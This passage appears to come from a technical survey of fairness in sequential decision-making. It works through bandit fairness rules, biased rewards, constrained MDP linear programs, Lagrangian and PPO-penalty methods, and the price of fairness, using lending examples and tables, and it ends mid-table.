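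However, the rule protects these people by making their treatment random. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, warn that random exploration may be unlawful in areas such as employment and essential financial services, because two people with similar features can receive different decisions. Applicants may also consider it unfair. These concerns apply to any learner that explores, but they are more serious for one that has to keep choosing evenly until it is nearly certain.

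Lee and colleagues suggest exploring in proportion to uncertainty. For instance, a bank could raise the chance of a loan when its prediction is unreliable because its records contain few people like the applicant. The exact rule forbids this, because when two options might be equally good, the learner cannot favour the less familiar one.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) instead bases fairness on the probabilities that the evidence supports. If one candidate has a 70% chance of being the better of two, given the evidence, that candidate can come first 70% of the time. The exact rule would require 50% until the evidence was almost conclusive. The probabilistic standard uses weak evidence straight away, but it requires everyone to accept the statistical model that produced the 70%.

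### What if the reward is biased?

The rule defines merit by the decision-maker's reward, which may be a poor measure of merit. Suppose a firm's reward is the rating that supervisors give its workers, and the supervisors rate members of group B ten points too low. A worker from B who deserves 75 gets 65, and a worker from A who deserves 70 gets 70. The rule then forbids the firm to favour the better worker, even if a manager knows about the prejudice and tries to compensate for it.

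Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a similar example from criminal justice, where the data record who was arrested, not who committed a crime. Even with an accurate reward, the rule shares a weakness of equality of opportunity, because it does not account for whether the bank's past refusals made group B less able to repay.

Jabbari and colleagues describe their rule as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. On this view, the objection is a reason to add further requirements, and the lower bound still holds because a corrected reward would take just as long to learn about. But this reply doesn't cover the firm in the example, where the rule itself prevents fair treatment.

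Another reply is to correct the reward. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, assume that each group's evaluations are shifted by a constant and that true value depends on measured characteristics in the same way in both groups. A learner can then estimate the shift and remove it. In the worst case, its regret over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. The regret is higher because the learner sometimes has to choose actions it knows to be poor in order to measure the bias. Strict meritocratic fairness would not allow it to favour those actions, even for the purpose of finding out who has merit.

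The correction also depends on an assumption that the biased data cannot confirm. Gaucher and colleagues assume that bias causes any constant difference between the groups that the measured characteristics don't explain. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (2019) instead assumes that the groups' true average rewards are equal. Chouldechova and Roth conclude that correcting biased data generally requires either knowing how the measurement went wrong or judging what unbiased data would look like.

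If a bias affects everyone in a group equally, it doesn't change their order within the group, so a decision-maker can compare each candidate with others from the same group. Gohar and colleagues trace this approach to work by Grazzi and colleagues in 2022. In the firm's case, a worker near the top of group B would count as highly as one near the top of group A, however prejudiced the supervisors were. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) combines a guaranteed share of opportunities for each group with selection by merit within it. Both methods ignore real differences between groups as well as those created by bias, so they suit cases where the bias is probably larger than any real difference.

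People can also manipulate rewards deliberately, as when sellers on a shopping site buy fake ratings. Zhang and Wang show that a small total amount of false data can lead a fair learner to make unfair decisions in a constant share of rounds without changing the order of its regret. When two options are almost equally good, favouring one of them barely reduces the learner's reward, so a company that monitors only its earnings would not notice. They propose an algorithm that requires stronger evidence before it favours anyone, with a regret that grows with the total corruption. This works against occasional fraud but not against a prejudice that affects every rating. A bias of 0.1 in each of a million ratings adds up to 100,000, and with that much corruption the guarantee allows a fixed loss of reward in every round.

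## How is a fair policy computed, and how is it learned when the dynamics are unknown?

In an ordinary MDP, a bank that knows the future value of each state can find its best policy one state at a time, by comparing lending with refusing and picking the better action. A fairness constraint rules out this method, because whether the bank may refuse a low scorer in group B depends on how many loans it makes to group A. Wen and colleagues therefore choose the actions for all states together by solving a linear program.

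### The linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Here the unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure, $\Lambda(s,a)$. The bank cannot set these shares of time freely, because people have to arrive in a state before they can spend time there. The flow constraints express this:

$$\sum_a \Lambda(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \Lambda(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

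The left side is the total share of time spent in $s'$. On the right, $p_0(s')$ is the share of people who start there, and $1-\gamma$ is the weight of the first round. Anyone in $s'$ in a later round came from some state in the round before, and the factor $\gamma$ discounts for the extra round.

The group is part of the state. If nobody changes groups, the best policy with equal total benefits comes from

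$$\max_{\Lambda \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\Lambda(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{g_A}\sum_{s \in A,\,a}\Lambda(s,a)\,b(s,a) = \frac{1}{g_B}\sum_{s \in B,\,a}\Lambda(s,a)\,b(s,a)$$

and the flow constraints. The bank then reads off its policy by asking how often it takes each action in a state, relative to the time spent there:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\Lambda(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\Lambda(s,a')}.$$

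Wen and colleagues prove that this method finds the best fair policy whenever a fair policy exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The method requires a finite number of states and known transition probabilities.

The bank needs to randomise in at most one state, and only between two actions there. This is because a solvable linear program of this kind has an optimal solution with no more positive unknowns than equations, and this one has one flow equation per state and one equation for fairness.

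### A bank with two kinds of borrower

Suppose borrowers repay with probability 0.9 if they are in a high state and 0.4 if they are in a low state. The bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so its expected profit on a loan is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ in the high state and $0.4 - 1.2 = -0.8$ in the low state. A borrower who repays is in the high state in the next period, one who defaults is in the low state, and a refused applicant's state doesn't change. Groups A and B are the same size, and everyone in A starts in the high state while everyone in B starts in the low state. The discount factor is 0.7.

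Without a fairness constraint, suppose the bank lends in the high state and refuses in the low one. A high-state resident is then worth

$$V_H = 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.9\,V_H, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_H = \frac{0.7}{0.37} \approx 1.89.$$

A single loan to a low-state resident would be worth $-0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 \times 1.89 \approx -0.27$, so the bank is right to refuse. The bank earns 1.89 from a member of group A and nothing from a member of group B. The discounted acceptance rate is $0.3/0.37 \approx 0.81$ in group A and zero in group B.

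Now require equal discounted acceptance rates. Let $h$ and $\ell$ be the shares of time in which the bank accepts a member of the group in the high and the low state, scaled so that each group's shares sum to 1. If the bank always lends in the high state, the flow constraints for that state are

$$\text{A:}\;\; h = 0.3 + 0.7\,(0.9h + 0.4\ell), \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\;\; h = 0.7\,(0.9h + 0.4\ell).$$

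In group A the bank keeps $\ell = 0$, which gives $h = 0.811$ as before. In group B the equation reduces to $h = 0.757\,\ell$. Setting $h + \ell = 0.811$ gives $\ell = 0.462$ and $h = 0.349$.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the high state | 0.811 | 0.349 |
| Accepted in the low state | 0 | 0.462 |
| Refused in the low state | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.811 | 0.811 |
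| Value to the bank per resident | 1.89 | −0.42 |

The value for group B is $(0.7 \times 0.349 - 0.8 \times 0.462)/0.3 \approx -0.42$. The total for one resident of each group therefore falls from 1.89 to 1.48, or about 22%. Equalising at a lower rate would reduce the total further, because lowering group A's rate by one percentage point loses the bank 0.023, while raising group B's by one point loses it 0.005.

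In the low state, the bank lends to a member of B with probability $0.462/(0.462+0.189) \approx 0.71$ and never lends to a member of A. Two people with the same record get different chances because their groups started with different distributions over the states. If the bank had to ignore group membership, it could equalise the rates only by lending with the same probability in both states. The best such policy lends to everyone and reduces the total by 32%, to 1.28.

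Patience removes the conflict. A first loan to a low-state resident breaks even when

$$-0.8 + 0.4\,\gamma \times \frac{0.7}{1 - 0.9\,\gamma} = 0, \qquad \text{that is, at } \gamma = 0.8.$$

Above 0.8 the bank lends to everyone for profit alone, both acceptance rates are 1, and parity costs nothing.

### Learning the probabilities first

The bank in the example knows that low-state borrowers repay 40% of the time. A real bank that refused them all would never learn their repayment rate. If the rate were actually 50%, lending to them would be profitable even without a fairness rule, since the break-even rate at $\gamma = 0.7$ is about 46%. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms for long-run fairness assume either known dynamics or the freedom to explore at random while learning.

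The simplest approach is to explore for a while, estimate the probabilities and then solve the linear program. The bank can keep acceptance rates equal while exploring by lending to everyone with the same probability, but then 60% of its loans to low-state borrowers end in default. The approach also works only when there are few enough states to visit each one many times.

For larger problems, Wen and colleagues search over policies directly. Their program draws a batch of policies at random, tries them out, keeps the best fraction and draws the next batch from policies close to those. It ranks policies by how close they come to meeting the constraint and, once they meet it, by reward. The search can get stuck at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. The exponential lower bound of Jabbari and colleagues does not apply to any of these methods, because they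 may favour a worse action while they learn.

### A price that rises while the constraint is violated

Most learning methods turn the constraint into a price. If the gap between the groups may be at most $\epsilon$, the **Lagrangian** is

$$L(\pi,\nu) = V^{\pi} - \nu\,\big(\text{gap}^{\pi} - \epsilon\big), \qquad \nu \ge 0.$$

For any fixed **multiplier** $\nu$, this is an ordinary learning problem with an adjusted reward. After each round of training, the program changes the price by a step of size $\eta$:

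$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \nu + \eta\,(\text{gap}^{\pi} - \epsilon)\big\}.$$

Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) use an update of this kind in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, and they also cap the multiplier.

For the two-state bank, let the gap be A's acceptance rate minus B's, with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and suppose every round trains a complete policy from the same starting point. The bank loses 0.513 if it raises B's acceptance rate from 0 to 1, so it refuses everyone in B when $\nu$ is below 0.513 and lends to all of them when $\nu$ is above it. Starting from $\nu = 0$, the bank refuses group B for seven rounds while $\nu$ climbs to 0.57. It then lends to everyone in B for three rounds, which pushes $\nu$ back below 0.513, and refuses them all again in the eleventh.

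No round produces the policy that lends with probability 0.71. In the long run the bank lends to group B in about 81% of rounds, so the average acceptance rate and average profit match the linear program's solution, but each round's policy treats the groups unequally. This does little harm in a simulator, and the bank can deploy a policy drawn at random from its past ones. If the rounds are real years of lending, group B goes seven years without a loan. Yu and colleagues note that, in general, Lagrangian methods satisfy the constraint once they converge but allow violations during training.

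The multiplier is a useful diagnostic. If no policy can meet the limit, it keeps rising until it reaches its ceiling. If it falls to zero and stays there, the most profitable policy appears to be fair already, as it is for this bank above $\gamma = 0.8$. But the multiplier also stays at zero when the bank measures the gap in a way that hides it.

### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty avoids the swings, but someone has to choose its size. Lear and Zhang subtract a multiple of the squared gap in qualification gains from the objective of PPO, the standard learning algorithm used in the lending simulations. A squared penalty weakens as the gap closes, so the program stops narrowing the gap when doing so would reduce the reward more than the penalty. With a penalty of $w$ times the squared gap in acceptance rates, the two-state bank would leave a gap of $0.513/(2w)$, which is 26 percentage points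 for $w = 1$ and 2.6 for $w = 10$.

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, use absolute gaps instead. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts

$$\lambda\,\Big(\alpha\,\big|\text{gap in rewards over the last episode}\big| + \beta\,\big|\text{gap in predicted future rewards}\big|\Big).$$

The experiments cover 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each of two simulations. One simulates a hospital that receives 300 patients a day, where three programs assign escorts, wards and doctors. The gap here is the difference in rewards between patients with impaired mobility and other patients. The comparison includes FEN and SOTO, two earlier methods for training several programs to act fairly together.

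| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards | Sent to a wrong ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 56% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 | 49% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 57% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 52% |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 62% |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 51% |

Fair-PPO had the smallest gap, 22% below PPO's, but treated 35% fewer patients. With one penalty setting, the gap was slightly larger than with no penalty. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO with a gap only a third larger, so patients with impaired mobility may well have been better off under SOTO. Every method sent about half of the patients or more to a wrong ward, which suggests that all the policies compared are far from good.

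The other simulation is a game in which agents grow and eat berries, and some agents can move only every second turn. FEN had the smallest gap in this game, but its agents ate the berries until few were left, and their average rewards fell well below those of the other methods.

Fair-PPO's uneven results may be partly due to its formula, which subtracts the gap over the last episode. That gap is calculated from decisions already made. Subtracting it lowers the score of the whole episode but doesn't by itself indicate which actions to change.

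### Penalising single actions

Yu and colleagues put the penalty where PPO decides which actions to favour. PPO estimates the **advantage** $\hat A$ of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. With $\Delta_t$ for the fairness gap at step $t$ and $\omega$ for the tolerance, their method replaces $\hat A$ with

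$$\beta_0 \hat A + \beta_1 \min(0,\; \omega - \Delta_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\; \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}),$$

where the last term applies only when $\Delta_t > \omega$. The $\beta_1$ term penalises a gap above the tolerance, and the $\beta_2$ term penalises a gap that grows. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers keep a system stable by making sure that its error shrinks at every step.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the gap is 0.20. Lending to the next applicant would reduce the gap to 0.19, and refusing would raise it to 0.22. The $\beta_1$ term subtracts $0.15\beta_1$ from both actions, but only the refusal loses a further $0.02\beta_2$. Subtracting the same amount from every action in a state does not, on average, change which action PPO comes to prefer, so the $\beta_2$ term, as written, has most of the penalty's influence on that preference. When Valdrighi and colleagues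 adapted the method to equal qualification rates, which the current decision can affect only later, they based the penalty on the next step's gap.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with plain PPO, with PPO that has a fairness penalty in its reward, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an earlier algorithm designed to respect limits throughout training. They used three simulated settings:

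- **Attention to incidents.** With five sites, both penalised versions of PPO earned about the same, and CPO did poorly. With ten sites, penalising the advantage clearly beat penalising the reward on both earnings and fairness. CPO was about as good there but took two to three times as long to train.
- **Lending.** The two penalised versions were closer together. CPO was among the fairest agents but failed to make a profit.
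- **Vaccination.** An agent gives out one vaccine per step in a small social network while a disease spreads, and the fairness gap compares vaccinations per new infection in two communities. Penalising the reward worked at least as well as penalising the advantage. The gap grew steadily under plain PPO and under a rule that vaccinated the best-connected people first.

The case for penalising the advantage thus rests mostly on the ten-site simulation. The method still requires choosing weights between reward and fairness, the three $\beta$s, although Yu and colleagues present it as a way to avoid doing so. They set the $\beta$s to 0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 for attention to incidents and to 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for lending. A user has to tune them again for each new setting.

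### What the guarantees promise

None of these penalty methods has a proven bound on unfairness during learning. Deng and colleagues prove such a bound for constraints that apply at every step, in problems with a limited number of states. Their algorithm estimates the dynamics from the histories of sampled individuals and plans with the estimates. Both the lost reward and the fairness violation approach zero as the number of episodes increases.

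Yin and colleagues extend such guarantees to continuous states and actions. In their model the state is the distribution of features and qualifications in the population, and an action is a whole decision rule, such as a pair of cut-offs. The learner commits to a policy for an episode of $H$ steps, observes the results and updates its estimates and its multiplier. After $K$ episodes, with high probability, the total lost reward and the total excess unfairness ("distortion") are both at most of the order of

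$$H^2\sqrt{d^3 K},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe the dynamics. The average per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

This bound is informative only after many episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no learner can lose more than $HK$ in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is lower than $HK$ only once $K$ exceeds $H^2 d^3$, which is ten million episodes with 100 steps and ten features.

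The definition of distortion is also lenient, because it sums the shortfalls of all episodes before setting a negative total to zero. An episode that is fairer than required therefore offsets one that is less fair. If the limit on average disparity per step is 0.05, a learner that alternates between episodes at 0 and episodes at 0.10 has no distortion. But gaps that favour different groups do not cancel, because disparity is never negative.

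The proof needs two further assumptions. First, some policy must keep disparity strictly below the fairness limit, which rules out requiring exact parity because disparity cannot be negative. Second, the dynamics must be linear in the $d$ features. In the experiments, a neural network estimated suitable features offline, so the learner started with some prior information.

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated population with features fitted to census data, where people copy strategies that succeed. Policies that optimised each round separately led to unequal qualification rates, even with a fairness penalty. The learner took lower rewards early on and moved both groups towards high qualification rates. In another simulation, where accepting more people made them less likely to qualify later, it learned to accept fewer people.

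Yin and colleagues also tried a standard deep learning method that minimises $(1-\lambda_t)$ times the loss plus $\lambda_t$ times the disparity, with $\lambda_t = t/H$. The weight on disparity is 0.1 a tenth of the way through an episode and 0.9 nine tenths of the way through. This allows temporary disparities that a constraint in every round would forbid. The method has no guarantee, but in one comparison its average loss was lower than that of the algorithm that has one. They add that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on real people, which may raise ethical problems.

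### Many overlapping groups

All of these methods become unwieldy when there are many groups. A bank may treat women and older people well on average but treat older women badly, so combinations of attributes matter too. If the bank records 20 yes-or-no attributes, they combine into about a million groups, and a separate multiplier for each would be impractical.

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game between a "regulator" and a "learner". The regulator finds the group that the current policy leaves furthest below a guaranteed minimum reward, without having to check every group, and puts extra weight on that group's rewards. The learner then solves an ordinary MDP with the reweighted rewards, and the two repeat these steps many times. When the groups have enough structure,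 as combinations of yes-or-no attributes do, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

A group's reward here is a total, so small groups find it harder to reach a common floor. If the population splits into 1,000 separate groups, the floor can be at most a thousandth of the total reward. Eaton and colleagues allow a different floor for each group, but someone has to choose those floors.

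The game produces a random mixture of all the policies the learner tried, and the guarantee covers only the mixture. Eaton and colleagues warn that any single policy in it might badly violate the constraints, as each policy of the alternating bank does. Their remedy is to count only violations, so a policy that exceeds the floor can no longer offset one that falls below it. They also cite a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues that avoids such cancellation by converging to a single policy.

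Their experiment used a simpler version of the algorithm, which always converges but can be extremely slow in the worst case. An agent moves around a small network and earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step depending on the kind of node. Without a constraint, it goes to a well-connected node and stays there. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each of three groups of nodes, all three groups reached the floor after a few iterations and stayed above it. The experiment supports the game's basic mechanism but does not test its main purpose, because the three groups do not overlap.

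### When the bank cannot see the gap

Every method so far needs to measure the gap it is supposed to close. When a bank uses outcomes from only the applicants it accepted, the measured gap in true positive rates is always zero, as in the first January example, so a multiplier never rises and an advantage penalty never applies.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending with a permitted gap of 0.05. In their simulation, the method of Yu and colleagues left a gap almost as large as plain PPO's, and two other methods designed to meet fairness or other constraints left gaps of 0.30 and 0.41.

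| Method | True gap | Accumulated reward (start: 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, accepted applicants only | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, all outcomes visible | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF with outright refusals | 0.05 | 1,326 |

Valdrighi and colleagues' method, SELLF, trains a second model to predict the outcomes of refused applicants. It penalises the advantage whenever the resulting estimate of the gap exceeds half the tolerance.

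The prediction model learns only from accepted applicants, who differ from refused ones. SELLF corrects for this by weighting the accepted applicants, using a method similar to the correction for police patrols. If people with a score of 3 make up 20% of refused applicants but only 2% of those accepted so far, each accepted applicant with that score counts ten times when the program estimates its errors on refused applicants. Such large weights make the estimate depend on a few people. SELLF therefore also penalises policies that separate accepted and refused applicants too sharply, which encourages the bank to accept some people it would otherwise refuse.

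When Valdrighi and colleagues made this last penalty too weak, the difference between the true and the estimated gap grew early in training. Doubling the penalty's strength from its best value made the bank accept too many people, which produced the largest true gap of any setting in the test that required decisions to be equally accurate in both groups.

With the right setting, SELLF was as fair as the version with access to every outcome (the paper's text gives both gaps as 0.05), and it earned more than that version because it accepted more people. But SELLF gained only 246 over its starting 1,000, compared with 625 for plain PPO.

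The results of the other two simulations were less encouraging. In one based on bail decisions, SELLF reduced the gap in accuracy from 0.09 to 0.05, but no method ended with more than its starting reward. One method finished every run with a reward of exactly 1,000, the same as it would get by refusing bail to everyone. In a simulation of admission to a preparatory course for Brazil's national school exam, SELLF reduced the gap in pass rates from 0.15 to 0.12. No method reached the limit of 0.05, because the students' starting points and the assumed dynamics mattered more than who got a place.

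The theory behind SELLF requires that anyone the bank might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. The version in the last row of the table breaks this rule by refusing everyone whose chance of acceptance is below 25%, and it still met the limit. So a bank might not need to lend to its riskiest applicants to learn.

Learning a fair policy through deployment would still require many experimental decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps, with one applicant per step and the outcome of every loan known immediately. A real bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and defaults during the experiment harm borrowers as well as the bank. Valdrighi and colleagues accept that learning through deployment may be infeasible where the stakes are high, and leave a version that learns from existing records to future work.

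## How much reward does long-run fairness cost?

In the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, SELLF gained about 61% less than plain PPO, while the fairest agent in the simulation by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues earned only about 8% less than PPO. The **price of fairness** expresses such losses as a fraction of the reward that the decision-maker could have had:

$$\text{price} = 1 - \frac{\text{highest reward of any fair policy}}{\text{highest reward of any policy}}.$$

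The simulated figures only approximate this fraction, because training may not find the best policy of either kind.

The term "price of fairness" comes from *The Price of Fairness* (2011), which studies how a central decision-maker divides resources among several parties and measures how much total utility they lose when the division must be fair. Jabbari and Wang count only the decision-maker's utility, and they take the worst case over all populations and payoffs. Under their definition, a lending rule that lowers the bank's utility by 1 and raises borrowers' utility by 10 has a positive price of fairness, even though it raises total utility.

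### Four kinds of applicant

Jabbari and Wang start from the one-round lending model of Liu and colleagues and sort applicants by a loan's expected effect on the bank's profit and the borrower's score. The last column uses the payoffs from Liu and colleagues' main experiment, in which the bank gains 1 and the score rises by 75 if the borrower repays, and the bank loses 4 and the score falls by 150 if the borrower defaults.

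| Category | Bank's expected profit | Expected score change | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Zero or more | Zero or more | 0.80 or more |
| Extractive candidates | Zero or more | Negative | Nobody |
| Investment candidates | Negative | Zero or more | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Negative | Negative | Below 0.67 |

The extractive category is empty because Jabbari and Wang, like Liu and colleagues, assume that a default harms the bank relatively more than it harms the borrower.

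The fairness constraint requires the groups' mean scores to differ by at most $\alpha$ after the loans. Unlike demographic parity and equality of opportunity, which constrain the lending decisions, it applies to their outcome. The bank can meet it by investing in group B or by holding down group A's scores.

### Why one round can cost almost everything

In a single round, the price of fairness can approach 1 as the permitted gap $\alpha$ approaches zero. Jabbari and Wang prove this first for two groups with no scores in common, then for groups whose score distributions differ in at most a small share $\epsilon$ of each group.

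An invented example with the payoffs above shows how this happens. Each group has 1,000 residents, of whom 990 almost never repay. The other ten always repay in group A, while in group B they have slightly lower scores and repay with probability 2/3. The distributions differ in only 1% of each group.

A bank that wants profit lends to the ten good borrowers in A. It earns 10, and A's mean score rises by 0.75 points. The bank cannot raise B's mean, because a loan to one of B's ten best borrowers leaves the score unchanged on average and any other loan in B lowers it. If we ignore the tiny initial difference in scores, the bank can keep the means equal only by refusing everyone, which earns nothing, so the price is 1.

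The amount of reward lost depends on how strict the limit is. If the means may differ by 0.075 points, the bank can make only one of its ten good loans and loses 90% of the reward. If they may differ by 0.75 points, it can make all ten and loses nothing. In the construction by Jabbari and Wang, the fraction of reward lost is roughly $1 - \alpha/\epsilon$, so the loss disappears once $\alpha$ is about as large as $\epsilon$. Fairness between nearly identical groups therefore greatly reduces reward only when the permitted gap is smaller than the difference between them.

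The proof for similar groups covers only "non-degrading" policies, which never lend to the lowest category. This restriction makes no difference in the example. The bank could cancel A's gains by also lending to people in A who will default, but that would take an average of half a default per good loan, losing the bank 2 for every 1 it earns from good loans.

Jabbari and Wang also give conditions that guarantee a smaller loss of reward. Group B must have enough profitable borrowers, or cheap enough investment candidates, for their gains to bring the gap within the limit. The guarantee is weak because its upper bound on the loss is always above 87.5%. In their one-round experiments, the loss fell to zero once the limit was loose enough, which took a looser limit with the FICO scores than with the artificial ones.

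### Investments that pay for themselves

Lending to an investment candidate can become profitable over many rounds, despite early losses that Jabbari and Wang call a "down payment". The borrower's score rises on average, so a bank that keeps lending can expect most such borrowers to reach the top of the scale, where they are as profitable as anyone else.

Suppose it takes ten years to bring group B to the top. During that time the fair bank loses 1 a year instead of earning 1, and afterwards it earns 1 a year under either policy. Over $T$ years, the fair bank earns $T - 20$ and the other bank earns $T$, so fairness reduces earnings by a fraction $20/T$, which is 20% over a century and 2% over a thousand years.

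The share of reward lost to fairness vanishes in the long run only because Jabbari and Wang add up the years without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss in this example would remain at about 19% however long the bank operated. With a factor of 0.9, the fair bank would lose money overall.

Jabbari and Wang prove a guarantee for each of two simple policies:

- **Scores change after every loan.** The bank lends to everyone in the profitable and investment categories who has not yet defaulted. With probability at least 99%, the gap between the groups shrinks, and the price falls to the order of the default probability.
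- **Scores change only after a series of loans.** The bank lends to everyone in those two categories, and each person's score changes according to the share of loans repaid. The gap again shrinks, and the price goes to zero.

Part of the explanation is that the benchmark changes over many rounds. The most profitable policy then also invests in these people, so the fair bank acts much like a patient bank that seeks only profit. This was true of the two-state bank in the previous section once its discount factor exceeded 0.8.

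### How strong are the assumptions?

When scores change after every loan, the theorem requires that defaults be very rare among the people the bank selects. The default probability may be at most

$$\frac{\beta}{N\,x_{\max}},$$

where $\beta$ is group A's initial lead in scores from people outside the lowest category, $x_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $N$ is a large constant. With a lead of 10 points on a scale of 100, and $N$ as low as 10, nobody selected may default more than 1% of the time.

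This assumption almost rules out the investment that the theorem is about. By definition, the bank loses money on an investment candidate. If the candidate defaults 1% of the time, the bank loses money only when a default costs it more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. In the table of categories, that ratio is four, so the bank already profits from lending to anyone who meets the assumption.

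The same theorem assumes that each success cuts the chance of failure to a third or less and that people with the top score always succeed. Jabbari and Wang justify the steep fall with a logistic curve, on which the chance of failure never reaches zero. Even a small risk matters because the policy drops anyone who defaults once. If top scorers defaulted 1% of the time, the bank would have dropped about 63% of them after 100 rounds.

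The policy with a series of loans does not require default to be rare, but the bank has to make at least $5(C^+ - C^-)\log T$ loans to each person per round, where $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the score changes after a success and a failure. If scores move by 2 points either way and the horizon $T$ is 100 rounds, the minimum is about 92 loans per person per round. The policy might suit small credit card purchases, but it would hardly suit mortgages.

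Both theorems also assume that the bank never lends to the lowest category, so any gap this category causes remains and can even grow. Suppose that in both groups, the average score is 40 in the lowest category and 75 among everyone else. The lowest category makes up 10% of group A and 30% of group B.

| | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 71.5 | 64.5 | 7 |
| After everyone else reaches 100 | 94 | 82 | 12 |

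This contradicts the claim that the gap shrinks. The proofs include only the lowest category's own scores in the final gap, which is correct if the category makes up the same share of each group. If its share is larger in the disadvantaged group, as one would expect, investing in everyone outside the category can leave that group further behind.

The guarantee of a small loss in reward also applies only when the limit on the gap between the groups' means is fairly loose. If the lowest category makes up 20% of each group and scores 40 on average, it contributes 8 points to each mean, and the permitted gap must be at least 8 points. Two groups whose means started 8 points apart would meet that limit before the bank made any loans.

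### One million simulated borrowers

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with 70% of them in group A. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, and the starting average was 90 in group A and 70 in group B. The chance of success rose linearly with the score, so the simulation did not meet the assumption that failures fall steeply.

They compared four policies. A myopic policy maximised immediate profit. A threshold policy did the same but limited the expected gap in mean scores to a small tolerance. A third policy used a linear program to force the expected gap to zero in every round. An investment policy maximised expected score growth with no fairness constraint.

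Averaged over five runs, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the other three policies. In a smaller simulation, with 10,000 people and 50 rounds, the gap followed the same pattern but varied more between runs.

This is good evidence that planning can matter more than imposing a fairness limit in each round. It is weaker evidence about how much reward is lost to fairness, because the other three policies all optimised one round at a time. Measuring that loss would require comparing the investment policy with the most profitable policy over all 100 rounds.

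The payoffs listed in the appendix would also create many extractive candidates, which the paper's assumptions rule out. The bank gains or loses 2, and borrowers gain 2 points or lose 14. If the appendix swapped the two losses, so that the bank loses 14 and borrowers lose 2, a typical member of group B is an investment candidate. With a 70% chance of repayment, a loan then loses the bank 2.8 on average and raises the borrower's score by 0.8 points, which would fit the reported results.

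### When the policy changes who applies

Most models of long-run fairness assume that the same people keep applying, as Dankloff and colleagues note. *Simulating Eutopia* drops this assumption by using a **performative MDP**. In an ordinary MDP, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and the reward $r(s,a)$ are the same whichever policy the bank follows. In a performative MDP they depend on the policy $\pi$:

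$$\mathcal{M}(\pi) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_\pi, r_\pi).$$

Two banks can make the same decision about the same applicant and still face different applicants next year if one of them usually refuses that applicant's group. In principle, a bank could include each group's willingness to apply in the model's state. But it can't observe willingness directly, and a group that has stopped applying provides no data to estimate it from.

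The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with initial wealth based on American census data. Men start about $13,000 richer on average. Loans average about $30,000. A repaid loan earns the bank 18% of the loan amount and increases the borrower's wealth by 17% of it. A default costs the bank the whole loan but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. Each person has a fixed probability of default between 5% and 25%, so growing richer does not make a borrower less likely to default.

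The number of applications from a group rises for a short time after each approval. It also depends on the group's mean wealth $\mu_g$ relative to the population mean $\bar\mu$, through a base rate proportional to

$$\max\big\{0.5,\; 2\,\big(1 + 2(\mu_g/\bar\mu - 1)\big)\big\}.$$

A group with 10% more wealth than average has a base rate of 2.4, while a group with 10% less has a rate of 1.6. Wealthier groups therefore apply more, receive more loans and become even wealthier.

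The main learner uses performative policy gradient, which simulates how the population will respond to a change of policy and accounts for that response when updating the policy. The researchers trained it for 1,000 episodes and then deployed it for 3,000, with 200 decision steps in each episode, and repeated this with 10 random seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds, with wealth in thousands of dollars.

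| What the bank optimises | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
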